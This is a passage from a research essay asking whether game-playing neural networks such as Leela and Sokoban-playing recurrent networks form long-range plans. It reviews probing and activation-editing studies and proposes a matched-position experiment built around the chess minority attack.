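If Leela represented a strategic goal in its middle layers, the override in the last layer could also suppress that goal's effect on the move, and the goal would not be visible in Leela's games.

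Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for what Leela has learned, and that Leela probably uses features that don't match them. They also haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes but ran the causal experiments on only one network. The override might be specific to chess, or it might depend on how Leela rescales its activations after each step. A version of Leela that rescales them before each step would help separate these explanations, but none exists.

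## Can a network that sees only the current position hold a plan?

The experiments on chess networks examine one position at a time, but a plan like the minority attack lasts 20 plies or more. A human player who has chosen a plan can remember it on the next turn, whereas the version of Leela in the look-ahead studies has no memory for storing it.

### The argument that it can't

Jenner and colleagues gave Leela each position as a separate input, and the network keeps nothing for the next turn. In symbols,

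π(a | s, h) = π(a | s) for every h,

where π(a | s, h) is the probability of move a in position s after the earlier moves h. If some activations stood for "weaken Black's queenside pawns" on turn 11, they no longer exist on turn 12.

It follows that the same position gets the same move, whatever route led to it. Suppose one player has put a rook on b1 to support the b-pawn, while another has moved it there only to escape a bishop's attack and means to play on the kingside. If the two boards match, the network treats them identically, although the two players would probably continue differently. So nothing in the network can play the part of a past decision, which both the persistence criterion and Bratman's idea of commitment seem to require. (The input does contain a trace of history, since it includes castling rights, which depend on whether the king and rooks have moved.)

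### Working the plan out afresh

A network doesn't need to remember a plan if it can work out the same one again from the board. Most steps of the minority attack make lasting changes to the position. A pawn on b4 can't go back, and a rook on b1 makes the next advance easier, so the attack now needs fewer moves and is more attractive than before. A strong player who takes over someone else's game can often tell from the board which plan is under way.

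Let G(s) be the goal that the network works out in position s. Its play will be as steady as that of a committed player if

G(sₜ₊₂) = G(sₜ)

on most turns, since the same player moves again two plies later. The goal then persists because the reasons for it persist.

This works less well when the board is a poor record of progress. Suppose a position suits an attack on either wing, and a program picks a wing at random each turn with equal chances. If its earlier moves didn't affect the odds, six moves in a row would fall on the same wing only about 3% of the time. In a real game, b4 would make later queenside moves more likely, but a quiet rook move that helps both attacks might not favour either wing.

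Slow manoeuvres are harder. A knight may have to pass through a bad square to reach a good one, and the network has to find the plan again from the bad square. If it fails, it may move the knight back.

### Play that looks planned

Steady play isn't proof of a plan either. Consider a program that tries every legal move and picks the one with the best forecast afterwards:

chosen move = the m that maximises V(s after m).

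People do use networks this way, and Jenner and colleagues note that it gives stronger play than the policy alone. The table shows invented forecasts for three steps of the minority attack, where 1 is a certain win for White and 0 is a certain loss. For simplicity, Black's replies do not change the forecast.

| White's move | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after the best other move |
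|---|---|---|---|
| Rab1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| b4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| b5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The program plays all three moves, but it chooses each one only for its immediate gain. If the forecast after Rab1 were 0.54, the program would play something else and might never begin the attack. A player with a plan could accept that temporary drop because the attack would still lead to 0.64.

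The steady rise also tells us something about the value network. If the attack works against good defence, a network that foresaw it would include most of the benefit in its first forecast. An accurate forecast of the program's own results can't rise on average, because it must satisfy

V(s) = average of V(next position),

taken over the moves that the players actually make. So if games from this position regularly went from 0.55 to 0.64, the network must have underrated the position to begin with.

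The scores for the separate steps may still reflect a kind of foresight. If having a rook on b1 was correlated with winning in the training games, the value network can favour Rab1 without working out during the game what the rook will do there.

AlphaZero's games contain long attacks that look very much like plans. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe many of them in *Game Changer* (2019). AlphaZero repeatedly advances its rook's pawn, often as far as h6, where the pawn takes squares away from Black's king. The pawn may stay there for a long time before the attack succeeds.

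This is good evidence that AlphaZero's play is coherent over long stretches, but it doesn't show where the coherence comes from. A value network that simply rates a pawn on h6 highly, and rates each piece a little higher as it approaches the king, could produce much the same games. AlphaZero also used search in these games, so some of the foresight may have come from the search.

### Past positions and the search tree

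In its original form, Leela has some memory because its input includes the last eight positions. Two routes to the same board can therefore lead to different moves if they differ within the last seven plies. In Evans's minority attack, though, Rab1 came 20 plies before the capture on c6, too early to be in this window. The history also contains only board positions, so the network would have to infer any earlier plan from its earlier moves, much as an opponent would.

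Before they retrained Leela to ignore the history, Jenner and colleagues tried replacing it with zeros, with repeated copies of the current board, and with a legal but meaningless sequence of moves. The output barely changed in most positions but changed a lot in some, and they couldn't tell why. They suggest that the opponent's last move may help the network notice a threat, which would be a tactical use. The network could also be using the history to pick up an earlier aim, but nobody seems to have checked.

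Leela lost no strength in the retraining, but the original network may still have used the history to stay with one of two equally good plans. Switching between them might weaken play too little to show up in the results.

The full engine has a second kind of memory in its search tree. AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the tree below the move it had played and reused it on the next turn (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chess engine of this type spends 480 visits on b4, 300 of them on the reply Black then plays. Its next search starts with those 300 visits, many of them on the continuation that made b4 look good.

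The search tree can carry a preference from one turn to the next, so an engine could play differently in the same position depending on how the game reached it. The tree stores moves, visit counts and forecasts, but has no separate entry for what the moves are meant to achieve. The network receives none of this, so the tree can't give it a plan.

### Reading plans from a network that plays Sokoban

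Other networks carry their activations from one move to the next. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the puzzle unsolvable.

DeepMind researchers introduced the network design, called DRC (for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. The main version has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square, and runs through all three layers three times before each step. It is recurrent, which means that it keeps a hidden state:

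zₜ = f(sₜ, zₜ₋₁).

The network's state after step t, zₜ, depends on the current board s and the previous state. The network computes its move from zₜ, so the same board can lead to different moves if the previous states differ.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this state. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. For every square, they trained one probe to predict whether the player will step onto it again and from which side, and another to predict whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Each probe takes only that square's activations as input and has just 160 parameters.

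The probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate while the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

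To test whether the network uses the routes, Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state in levels that have a short route and a longer one. The edit is

g′ = g + wₖ,

where g is the list of activations for one square and wₖ is the probe's direction for a prediction k. They added the direction for "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long way round in 90% to 99% of levels, and pushed a box the long way round in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

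This is stronger than the causal evidence from chess, because the researchers inserted a different plan and the network carried it out. But they repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would have kept to the new route by itself.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and tested it on harder levels. Their probe for boxes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. They could lock the network into either of two equally good plans by editing its state. When they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually found and followed a better one.

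The player also often walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step lowers its score. The predicted routes improve faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The network appears to use the extra steps to finish its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

### How the network builds a route

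*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the mechanism in the same network. Each of the three layers has 32 activations per square, which form 32 maps of the board, or channels, for 96 in all. The paper identified 59 of these as path channels, which store future moves. Most path channels each represent a single direction. If the "right" channel for boxes is high on a square, the network will later push a box right from that square.

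The network starts a route with a few active squares beside each box and each target. Small tables of weights, called plan-extension kernels, then copy the activation from a square to its neighbour in the same direction. Other kernels turn the route, but they are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels pass back along the route until the route fades and another can take over. When two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to a search from both ends, but the 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans.

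Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

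Another experiment changed the network's hidden state, which serves as its memory, and kept the board the same. The level had a route of 13 squares and one of 7. When the hidden state initially encoded all but the last two squares of each route, the network took the longer one. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter. A chess network without memory could not behave this way, since the board was the same both times.

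The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 board its plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares. They fade because each square passes on only part of the activation. In a simplified calculation with an invented figure of 80% per square, the share left after n squares is 0.8ⁿ, which is 11% after ten squares and 4% after fifteen.

Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 would raise the fraction retained per square from 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after fifteen squares. When the researchers made this change in the actual network, it could solve a version of the level as large as 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, the activations became chaotic and the plan got stuck. The limit applies to the length of one route, so it doesn't conflict with predictions 50 steps ahead on small boards, where the player has several boxes to move.

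### Sokoban without memory

Both groups also studied Sokoban networks that, like the retrained Leela, see only the current board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could read future pushes from their network with an F1 score of 84.5%, where 100% would mean no missed pushes and no false ones. The plan was in place at the first step and didn't improve at later steps, because the network recomputed it each time. The early predictions matched pushes made many steps later, so the recomputed plans must have stayed fairly stable.

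Bush and colleagues edited the activations of a similar network and again redirected the player and the boxes. The edits worked most reliably in the first layer. They call this evidence preliminary.

These results support the reply to the memorylessness argument. A network can form a long plan from the current board, act on it, and form much the same plan again at the next step. Sokoban makes this easy, though, because the position of a partly moved box shows how far the plan has progressed, and no opponent interferes. Memory also seems to help, since the network without it solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels and the recurrent one solved 76.6%, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

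The table applies the five criteria for a plan to both kinds of network.

| Criterion | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from move order | Partly met. The arrows fix each box's route but leave open much of the order in which the boxes move. | Partly met, for the same reason. |
| Goal dependence | Met. A route fades when a wall cuts it off from the target. | Some examples, in which the plan changes from layer to layer. |
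| Causal use | Met. Editing the route changes what the player does. | Probably met, on preliminary evidence. |
| Persistence | Met. The network carries routes from step to step and relies on them. | Met only in the sense that the network keeps finding the same plan. |
| Revision when refuted | Met. The network replaces blocked routes, even when walls appear during a level. | It can respond to a new board, but researchers have tested this less. |

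### Do box routes resemble strategy?

In Sokoban, a push can be as irreversible as a pawn move, and the nearest target can be the wrong one to fill first. The recurrent network solved some levels only when it had extra time to wait. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It also sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to a second and then comes back to the first. It keeps the first box's route while it moves the second, though Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues can't yet explain when it switches.

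These plans are closer to tactics than to long-term strategy. Both groups define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a ladder in Go would fit that definition. A player can check a box route square by square without judging lasting advantages. The input also includes the goal, since the targets are marked on the board. In chess, when White starts a minority attack, nothing on the board marks c6 as the place for a weak pawn.

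Sokoban has no opponent either. Bush and colleagues tried a simplified Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player, and found little sign of the complete routes they had seen in Sokoban. They could read from the network which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps, and the network seemed to change large parts of its route as it played. These results are also preliminary, but they suggest that long exact routes are less useful when something on the board can respond to the player.

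The mechanism may not carry over to strategic goals. A small kernel can extend a box route because each square is next to the last one. But White creates a weak pawn on c6 through moves by several pieces, on different squares and in no fixed order, so a chess network would have to represent that goal in some other way.

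## Why have the experiments found only tactics, and how could one test for plans?

The Sokoban researchers knew what a box route looks like and could compare every predicted push with what the network did next. Tactical puzzles in chess also have known solutions to check against, and the look-ahead experiments on Leela rely on them. Quiet positions don't have such solutions, which makes every stage of an experiment harder, from choosing the positions to scoring the result.

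### A single line as the answer key

To train a probe, researchers need a correct answer for each position. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for testing language models, gives the usual reason for using puzzles: each has a unique best move. The Lichess collection also lists the moves that follow, so Jenner and colleagues could look up the third ply.

Nobody can look up the next moves of a minority attack in this way, because White can begin it with a4, b4 or a rook move. If a probe predicts Rab1 and White plays a4, the prediction is wrong, even though the probe may have detected the right plan.

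*ChessQA* has a separate category for long-term understanding, in which the model must estimate an engine's numerical evaluation of a position. An engine can supply this number for quiet positions too. But the number combines all the features of the position, so we can't infer from it which plan a player has in mind. White might be half a pawn better in one position because Black has a weak pawn on c6, and in another because Black's king is exposed.

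### Filters that favour forced play

A typical minority attack would fail almost every condition Jenner and colleagues used to filter their puzzles. Leela would have to give each of White's moves a probability of at least 50%, which is unlikely when three or four moves are about equally good. Black's reply would have to be obvious, but Black usually has several reasonable replies when White makes no threat. The weak network would also have to miss White's moves, but it might find them because b4 is so common in this pawn structure.

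The filter made sense because Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead was most likely, and they explicitly don't claim that Leela uses look-ahead everywhere. But if Leela has a separate mechanism for quiet play, that mechanism could easily have had no effect on the published results.

The choice of puzzles can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues trained their simple units on positions from ordinary rated games, and the units they describe still mostly concern pieces, captures, checks and threats. This may be partly because they confirmed what a unit responds to by writing a rule that a program can check, such as "a square that the player's own bishop can reach", and counting how often the unit's activity matched the rule. Such a rule would be much harder to write for "White is preparing to weaken c6". Their list is not exhaustive, and they suggest that some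 units may be hard to interpret because people have a limited understanding of whole-board features. Units for strategic ideas could be among those that nobody has labelled yet.

### Altered positions that spoil a combination

Jenner and colleagues used a program to alter positions for their patching experiments. To limit the number of candidates, they never had it move a pawn to another square. The program kept only alterations that made Leela assign very little probability to the winning move.

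One alteration is often enough to ruin a combination, as when a piece on h6 prevents the rook from giving mate. Plans tend to be more robust. If White's rook is on c1 instead of b1, White can usually still carry out the minority attack, perhaps in a different order. Such an alteration would probably barely change Leela's move probabilities, so the program would discard it.

Removing a single piece can also tell us about strategy. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) removes pieces to estimate how much each one contributes to an engine's evaluation, and notes that players have long done this in their heads as a form of strategic analysis. For example, if we remove Black's c-pawn, White can no longer make it weak. But removing it also leaves White a pawn ahead and opens a file, and patching can't show which of these changes affected Leela's choice. A better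 altered copy would keep the material, the pawns and the immediate threats the same and change only which plan works.

### Looking for the square where a piece lands

The probes in the look-ahead experiments predict the target squares of future moves. In a minority attack, such a probe might well pick out c6, where White captures and Black recaptures. We could conclude that Leela represents a future move to c6, but not that White is aiming to leave Black with a weak pawn there. White might only want to exchange pawns or open a file.

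Whether a pawn on c6 is weak depends on what is on other squares, for example whether Black still has a b-pawn to defend it and whether White's rooks can reach the c-file. Leela might therefore spread this information over much of the board. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz acknowledges that the experiments may miss effects distributed over several components.

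### One move as the measure of success

The look-ahead experiments mostly measure how an intervention changes the probability of a single next move. This can hide the effect of a plan if several moves serve it equally well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b4, a4, Rab1 and Rfc1 each have a probability of 22.5%, and all other moves together have 10%. A researcher then removes the goal of weakening c6, which lowers the raw score of each of the four moves by 1. Because the probabilities must add up to one, each of the four falls only to 19.2%, a drop of 0.2 in log-odds. If the single winning move in a puzzle lost the same raw score while the other moves kept theirs, its log-odds would drop by 1. The same intervention would therefore look five times as strong in a puzzle as in a quiet position.

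Cruz saw a milder form of this in the puzzles with two good lines, where patching had smaller effects, largely because Leela divides its probability between the lines.

Litman's study of Maia-3 avoided the problem by measuring raw scores. It is also one of the few published experiments that include quiet moves. Litman counted a move as quiet if it creates no new attack, gives no check, captures nothing and doesn't leave the moved piece open to capture for free, and used the quiet move that Maia-3 ranked highest in each position. However, Litman chose the positions because they contain a fork that wins the queen. The quiet move is therefore usually a missed opportunity, and the experiment provides little evidence about positions where quiet play is best. Litman also mentions earlier work on a smaller version of Maia-3, in which one attention head makes "aimless" knight moves less likely. This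 seems closer to strategy, although a move can have an immediate purpose without being part of a plan.

Measuring only the final output could also miss a long-term goal that the last layer overrides, as it often overrides the winning move in the forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues.

Chess research generally concentrates on choosing moves. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026, on people as well as programs. Of these, 63 dealt with choosing a move and 17 with strategic planning, which they define as forming or comparing goals that organise a series of actions beyond immediate tactics. They did not accept good moves alone as evidence of planning. Only six of the 24 groups on neural and reinforcement-learning systems dealt with planning. The counts are approximate because nobody independently repeated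 the whole classification.

### When does finding nothing count as evidence?

Leela may have strategic plans that the experiments have not found. In the look-ahead research, one method has sometimes missed something that another detected. For instance, Cruz found that patching the squares of the opponent's later moves had little effect, but probes could still predict those moves.

Lin and colleagues give an even clearer example. In the position where BT4 undervalues a mate on h7, they cut the connection from the bishop on d3 in all three units they had found that carry information about its control of h7. The mate needs the bishop's support, but the mate's probability fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Lin and colleagues explain that similar units in different layers can do the same work, so removing one has little effect. When they subtracted twice each unit's normal contribution, the probability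 fell to 0.7%. This goes beyond removing the information, so it may exaggerate the units' importance, but it shows that the first result alone was weak evidence that the units don't matter.

How much we learn from a negative result depends on how likely the test was to detect a plan if there was one. Let p be the probability that the network has a plan before the test, d the chance that the test detects an existing plan, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a plan becomes

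p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose the probability that a network forms long-range plans is 50%, and a test for them has a 5% false positive rate. If the test detects only 10% of plans, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 49%. If it detects 90%, the probability falls to about 10%. The puzzle experiments had very little chance of detecting a strategic plan, so they are hardly evidence against one.

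One way to estimate d would be to build a network known to use a plan and check whether the test can detect it. For example, researchers could retrain a copy of Leela with an extra input that means "play on the queenside" or "play on the kingside", using games in which White played on the chosen side. If the copy follows the instruction, it must be using that information. A test that can't detect the difference between the two instructions inside this copy would be too weak to rule out a plan in the original. Success would be less conclusive, since a plan that researchers put in may be easier to detect than one that arose in ordinary training.

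The researchers would also have to check whether Leela carries out the minority attack when it plays without search. If it rarely does, there may be no plan to find in these positions.

### Sixteen million lines and one weak pawn

The main practical obstacle is the lack of a single correct line. Suppose both players have four nearly equal moves at every ply. After three plies, the distance in Jenner and colleagues' main experiments, there are already 4³ = 64 possible lines. After 12 plies, which is six moves by each player, there are

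4¹² = 16,777,216.

If all the lines are equally likely, even the best probe would predict the whole line correctly only once in about 16.8 million attempts. A researcher who used one of these lines as the correct answer would conclude that the network contains no information about the future, even if it had a perfectly clear plan.

But many of these lines lead to the same result. Suppose 10 million of them, about 60%, end with a weak black pawn on c6. White plays a4 before Rab1 in some and after it in others, but the order makes no difference to the pawn. One could then train a probe to predict the resulting structure instead of the moves that lead to it.

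Researchers wouldn't need to examine all the lines to obtain this label. They could have the network play N games from the same position, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities, and calculate

y(k) = (1/N) Σ c(sₖ).

Here sₖ is the position k plies later in each game, and c(sₖ) is 1 if Black has a weak pawn on c6 and 0 otherwise. The average, y(k), is the share of games in which the pawn is weak then. With 200 games and a true share of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The error depends on the number of games, not on the number of possible lines. At 24 plies, closer to the length of a real minority attack, four choices per ply would give about 281 trillion lines, but 200 games would still be enough.

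Mistakes accumulate in random play. If each move has a 2% chance of being a blunder, 38% of games will contain at least one within 24 plies. A separate engine should therefore check the moves and exclude any that are clearly worse than the best move.

Poupart has shown that researchers can collect continuations from ordinary positions on a large scale. The training data came from 200,000 positions, drawn at random from engine games after at least the first 20 plies. The labels marked better and worse lines, as in the work on dynamic concepts, and did not name a structure. Some of Poupart's features responded to one particular line, as if the autoencoder had memorised it. To avoid this, a new study should keep all positions from the same game in one set, either training or test.

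### A proposed test on the minority attack

With these labels, one could design an experiment around the minority attack. The design below is only a proposal, with illustrative numbers.

To test for plans, researchers could collect pairs of positions with identical pawn structures but different best plans. Suppose both positions have the pawns of the Exchange Variation, and both kings have castled kingside. In one, Black has a knight on f8 and the minority attack works well. In the other, the knight is on d7 and can reach c4 via b6, so Black can block the attack with ...b5, and White may do better on the kingside. An engine would have to confirm that the best plans differ. The reason for the difference should also vary from pair to pair, or a classifier could succeed just by looking for this knight.

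Ideally, the best next move would be the same in both positions, such as a rook move that fits either plan. A probe could not then identify the plan just from the move the network is about to play.

Pawn structure predicts the usual plan so well that a probe could score highly on ordinary positions by using the pawns alone. The two positions in a matched pair have the same pawns but different plans. A baseline classifier that sees only the pawns must give the same answer for both, so it gets one right and scores 50%.

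The researchers should also compare the probe with classifiers that see the whole board, with a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and with a classifier that sees only Leela's probabilities for the present move. A network without memory computes everything from the board, so a powerful enough classifier could always match the probe. The comparisons should therefore test whether Leela has already computed something that a simple classifier can't.

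The researchers would train separate probes to predict the structure 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 plies later, using only starting positions in which White's b-pawn has not yet moved. If the probes' advantage over the baselines disappears after about seven plies, the result would fit the look-ahead already found. If the advantage lasts to 16 or 20 plies, Leela must contain some information about the distant structure that is hard to read from the board.

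To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers would try to steer White's play by adding to Leela's activations the direction that separates the two plans, much as Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela towards riskier moves. The edited network would play White for 24 plies against an unedited copy. The researchers would record how many moves of the minority attack White makes, in any order, and how often Black ends up with a weak pawn.

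They should run the experiment once with the edit at every turn and once with the edit only at the first. Because the retrained Leela has no memory, a single edit can affect later turns only through the moves already played. If White still completes the attack after the single edit, this would suggest that Leela can recognise a plan from its first step and continue it.

Suppose the unedited network completes the attack in 20% of games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 135 games in each group, preferably from different starting positions.

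Any large change to the activations could make White play strange moves, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size and with directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. They should also check that White's moves remain reasonably good.

Two further sets of positions would show whether the direction represents a goal. In one, Black's c-pawn has already left the board, so White can't create a weakness on c6, and the edit should not make b4 and Rab1 more attractive. In the other, Black has just blocked the attack with ...b5, and White should look for a different way to create a weakness on the queenside, as Donner did against Hort.

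### How to read the results

The table lists the main possible outcomes. Only the first would support a plan.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The edit makes Rab1, a4 and b4 more likely, in various orders. It has no such effect when c6 can't become weak, and White changes the method after ...b5. | A plan |
| White captures on c6 more often when the capture is already possible, but doesn't prepare it any more often. | A static preference for weak enemy pawns |
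| White pushes the b-pawn more often, even when Black has no pawn to weaken. | Neither. The direction represents a habit. |
| The probe beats the baselines, but the edit does no more than random directions. | Neither. The information is there, but Leela may not use it. |
| The probe does no better than the baselines. | Neither. This is evidence against a plan only if the same method finds one in the copy with the extra input. |

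The hardest alternative to planning to rule out is a static preference combined with short look-ahead. If Leela favors positions with weak enemy pawns and can look seven plies ahead, it might play b5 because it already has information about the capture on c6 and Black's recapture. In the last few moves of the attack, this would look like planning. The strongest evidence for a plan would therefore come from early moves such as Evans's Rab1, played 20 plies before the capture.

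Leela may also have learned the typical moves of the minority attack from training games with this pawn structure. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that researchers increasingly use unfamiliar positions and altered rules to distinguish general skill from memory. Here the researchers could reflect the board left to right, so that the a-file becomes the h-file and White attacks on the other wing. Once neither side can castle, the rules are the same in both directions and the best moves are exact mirror images. But the reflected positions are rare in real games, so learned habits would be less useful in them. If the same edit, also reflected, still led White to prepare the attack, memory of typical moves would be a much less likely explanation. If the edit failed, Leela might lack a general plan or might just be unfamiliar with the positions, so the researchers would first have to check how well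 it plays them without any edit.
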